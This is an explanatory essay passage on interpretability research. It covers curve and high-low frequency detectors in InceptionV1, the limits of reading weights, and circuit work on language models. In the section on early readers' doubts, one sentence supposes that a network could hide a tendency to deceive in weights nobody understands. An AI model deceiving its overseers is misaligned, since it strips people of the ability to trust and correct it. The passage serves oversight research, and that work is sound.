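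All these tests depend on which images the researchers try. The weights apply to every image. Between an early curve detector in mixed3a and a mixed3b detector of similar orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Suppose the later neuron reads three points on the path, with a weight of +1 for early detectors of its own orientation and −1 for those of the opposite one:

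| Image | Matching early detectors | Opposite early detectors | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Opposite curve | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the neuron also responded strongly to something unrelated, such as dogs' noses, some large weights should come from features of noses. Olah and colleagues found no sign of such a response, but they did not understand many of the smaller weights.

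In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of InceptionV1's curve-detection algorithm by setting the weights of an artificial version by hand. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as InceptionV1's own did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because a wrong account would be unlikely to reproduce the behaviour. The result shows that the algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, though InceptionV1's neurons may do more.

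### A feature nobody had predicted

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 neurons in mixed3a that nobody had expected. Each responds to fine detail (high frequency) on one side of its receptive field and smooth or blurry areas (low frequency) on the other. Photographs that activate these neurons typically show something sharp, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of an out-of-focus background. Curve detectors were easy to guess because animals have them too, so this less predictable discovery helps answer the objection that researchers find only what they expect to find.

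The optimized images suggested what these neurons detect but not how the network builds them. The neurons might combine earlier units that already respond to a change of texture in a certain direction, or they might combine a general detector of fine detail with a general detector of smoothness beside it. The weights mostly supported the second possibility. The strongest inputs fell into two groups, which were the same across the whole family, and the positions of the positive and negative weights varied with orientation.

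Schubert and colleagues labelled the two groups by testing them with drawn patterns of varying fineness, rather than relying on pictures of features. One group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, almost regardless of orientation. In the next layer, 8 of the 20 neurons with the largest weights from this family help detect boundaries. Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30% of the way through the network.

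Olah and colleagues had written that finding a feature in biology after artificial networks had predicted it would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar feature. Like Walker and colleagues, the researchers optimized images on a model of mouse neurons, but they made 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while still exciting it strongly in the model. Many neurons responded strongly when one part of the receptive field contained a fixed pattern and the other contained any crop of a certain texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern.

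When Ding and colleagues showed the images to the mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image. The researchers themselves compare these neurons to high-low frequency detectors. This is the best biological support so far for the feature, but the match is partial because the mouse neurons also tolerate shifts in only one part of their receptive field. The tests that linked the neurons to object boundaries used the model rather than live animals, and a convolutional model might introduce preferences that the neurons don't have.

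### Where circuits still depend on pictures

The evidence for curve detectors largely answers the objection that optimized images are misleading, at least for those neurons. The researchers tested weak as well as strong responses, used drawings made without a regularizer, and could trace the weights back to the pixels because only a few layers lay between. Researchers rarely study other units this thoroughly. The study of ten neurons took months, although the team had expected it to take a week.

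In later layers, a neuron's label depends on the labels of the neurons that feed it. *Zoom In* describes a circuit across four layers in which separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, inhibit each other, and then feed neurons that respond to both. The weights fit this description only if the neurons detect what their pictures and photographs suggest. Olah and colleagues proposed editing the weights to test the account, but left that for a later article. A mistaken label in such a circuit could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the neurons in the layers above and below were labeled from similar pictures.

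Even a correct label can be too abstract. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds at two other orientations. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains all three responses.

Reading weights brings errors of its own. To link layers that aren't adjacent, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights together and ignore the ReLUs in between. They warn that this fails for boundary detectors. Let L and R be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right, and let a boundary neuron add up two high-low detectors:

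ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

With L = 3 and R = 1, the result is 2. Without the ReLUs, the terms cancel and the result is 0 for every image, which would wrongly suggest that fine detail has no effect on the neuron. Voss and colleagues also say they don't know how much the long tail of small weights matters. Polysemantic neurons make the analysis harder still, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

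### What early readers doubted

When *Zoom In* appeared, one reader in an online discussion feared that researchers would learn to explain 95% of a network's weights convincingly but miss something important in the other 5%, such as a tendency to deceive. Another replied that something so complex was unlikely to arise there by chance. A third doubted this because adversarial examples suggest that networks routinely use patterns people can't interpret.

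The most useful reply proposed rebuilding the network from the parts that people understand and measuring how much performance it loses. A large loss would count against the whole approach. The handwritten curve detectors are a small version of this test for one family of neurons.

Another reader thought that very deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to a running result, looked more like a gradual adjustment of the data than a series of readable steps. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors occur in such networks, but both are early features, so they are weak evidence about the later layers.

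### From images to text

Olah and some of the others later turned to language models but kept the aim of explaining a network through features and the connections between them. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) still defends starting from small parts, because a search for an expected feature can easily seem to find it where it doesn't exist. For example, a linear classifier will "find" a dog-head detector in the layer before an image network forms one, because that layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes already predict dog heads well.

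The idea of families also carried over to language models. Some of their neurons seem to respond to a particular piece of text in a particular language, much as each curve detector responds to a particular orientation. But most of Olah's examples of larger structure still come from image networks, because superposition made such structure much harder to find in language models.

Optimizing inputs worked poorly for language models. Optimization builds an image through many small changes to pixel values, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, but it can't change text this gradually because each word comes from a fixed list. It can adjust the vectors that represent words inside the model, but the resulting vectors usually don't match any word and can't be read as text. Researchers therefore came to rely more on dataset examples, which for language models are passages that strongly activate a neuron or a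 learned direction.

Researchers also now describe many circuits in terms of learned directions instead of neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025, trains a more readable substitute for the layers that contain a language model's neurons, then traces how the substitute's features influence one another on a given prompt. This avoids many polysemantic neurons, but the resulting graph describes the substitute, so researchers have to check that the original model works the same way.

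Researchers still want to interpret weights because weights would give an account that holds for every prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) explains that superposition makes this difficult even in a very small model, partly because each neuron contributes to several features and its role depends on the context.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to read. Voss and colleagues had hoped that sparse networks might get rid of the small weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports language models whose weights are mostly zero and whose circuits people can follow in detail. Sparsity makes the models less capable, and keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) raises the possibility that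 a small circuit cut out of such a model is readable but does not reflect how the whole model does the task.

This work on text makes little use of synthesized images. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used them mostly on image models, to suggest labels for learned features and to give an overview of a layer, usually alongside real images. In an online catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons, pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0* show the optimized image, labelled a "visual hypothesis", next to ten photographs. Synthesized images have a more central role in neuroscience because researchers can test them on animals.
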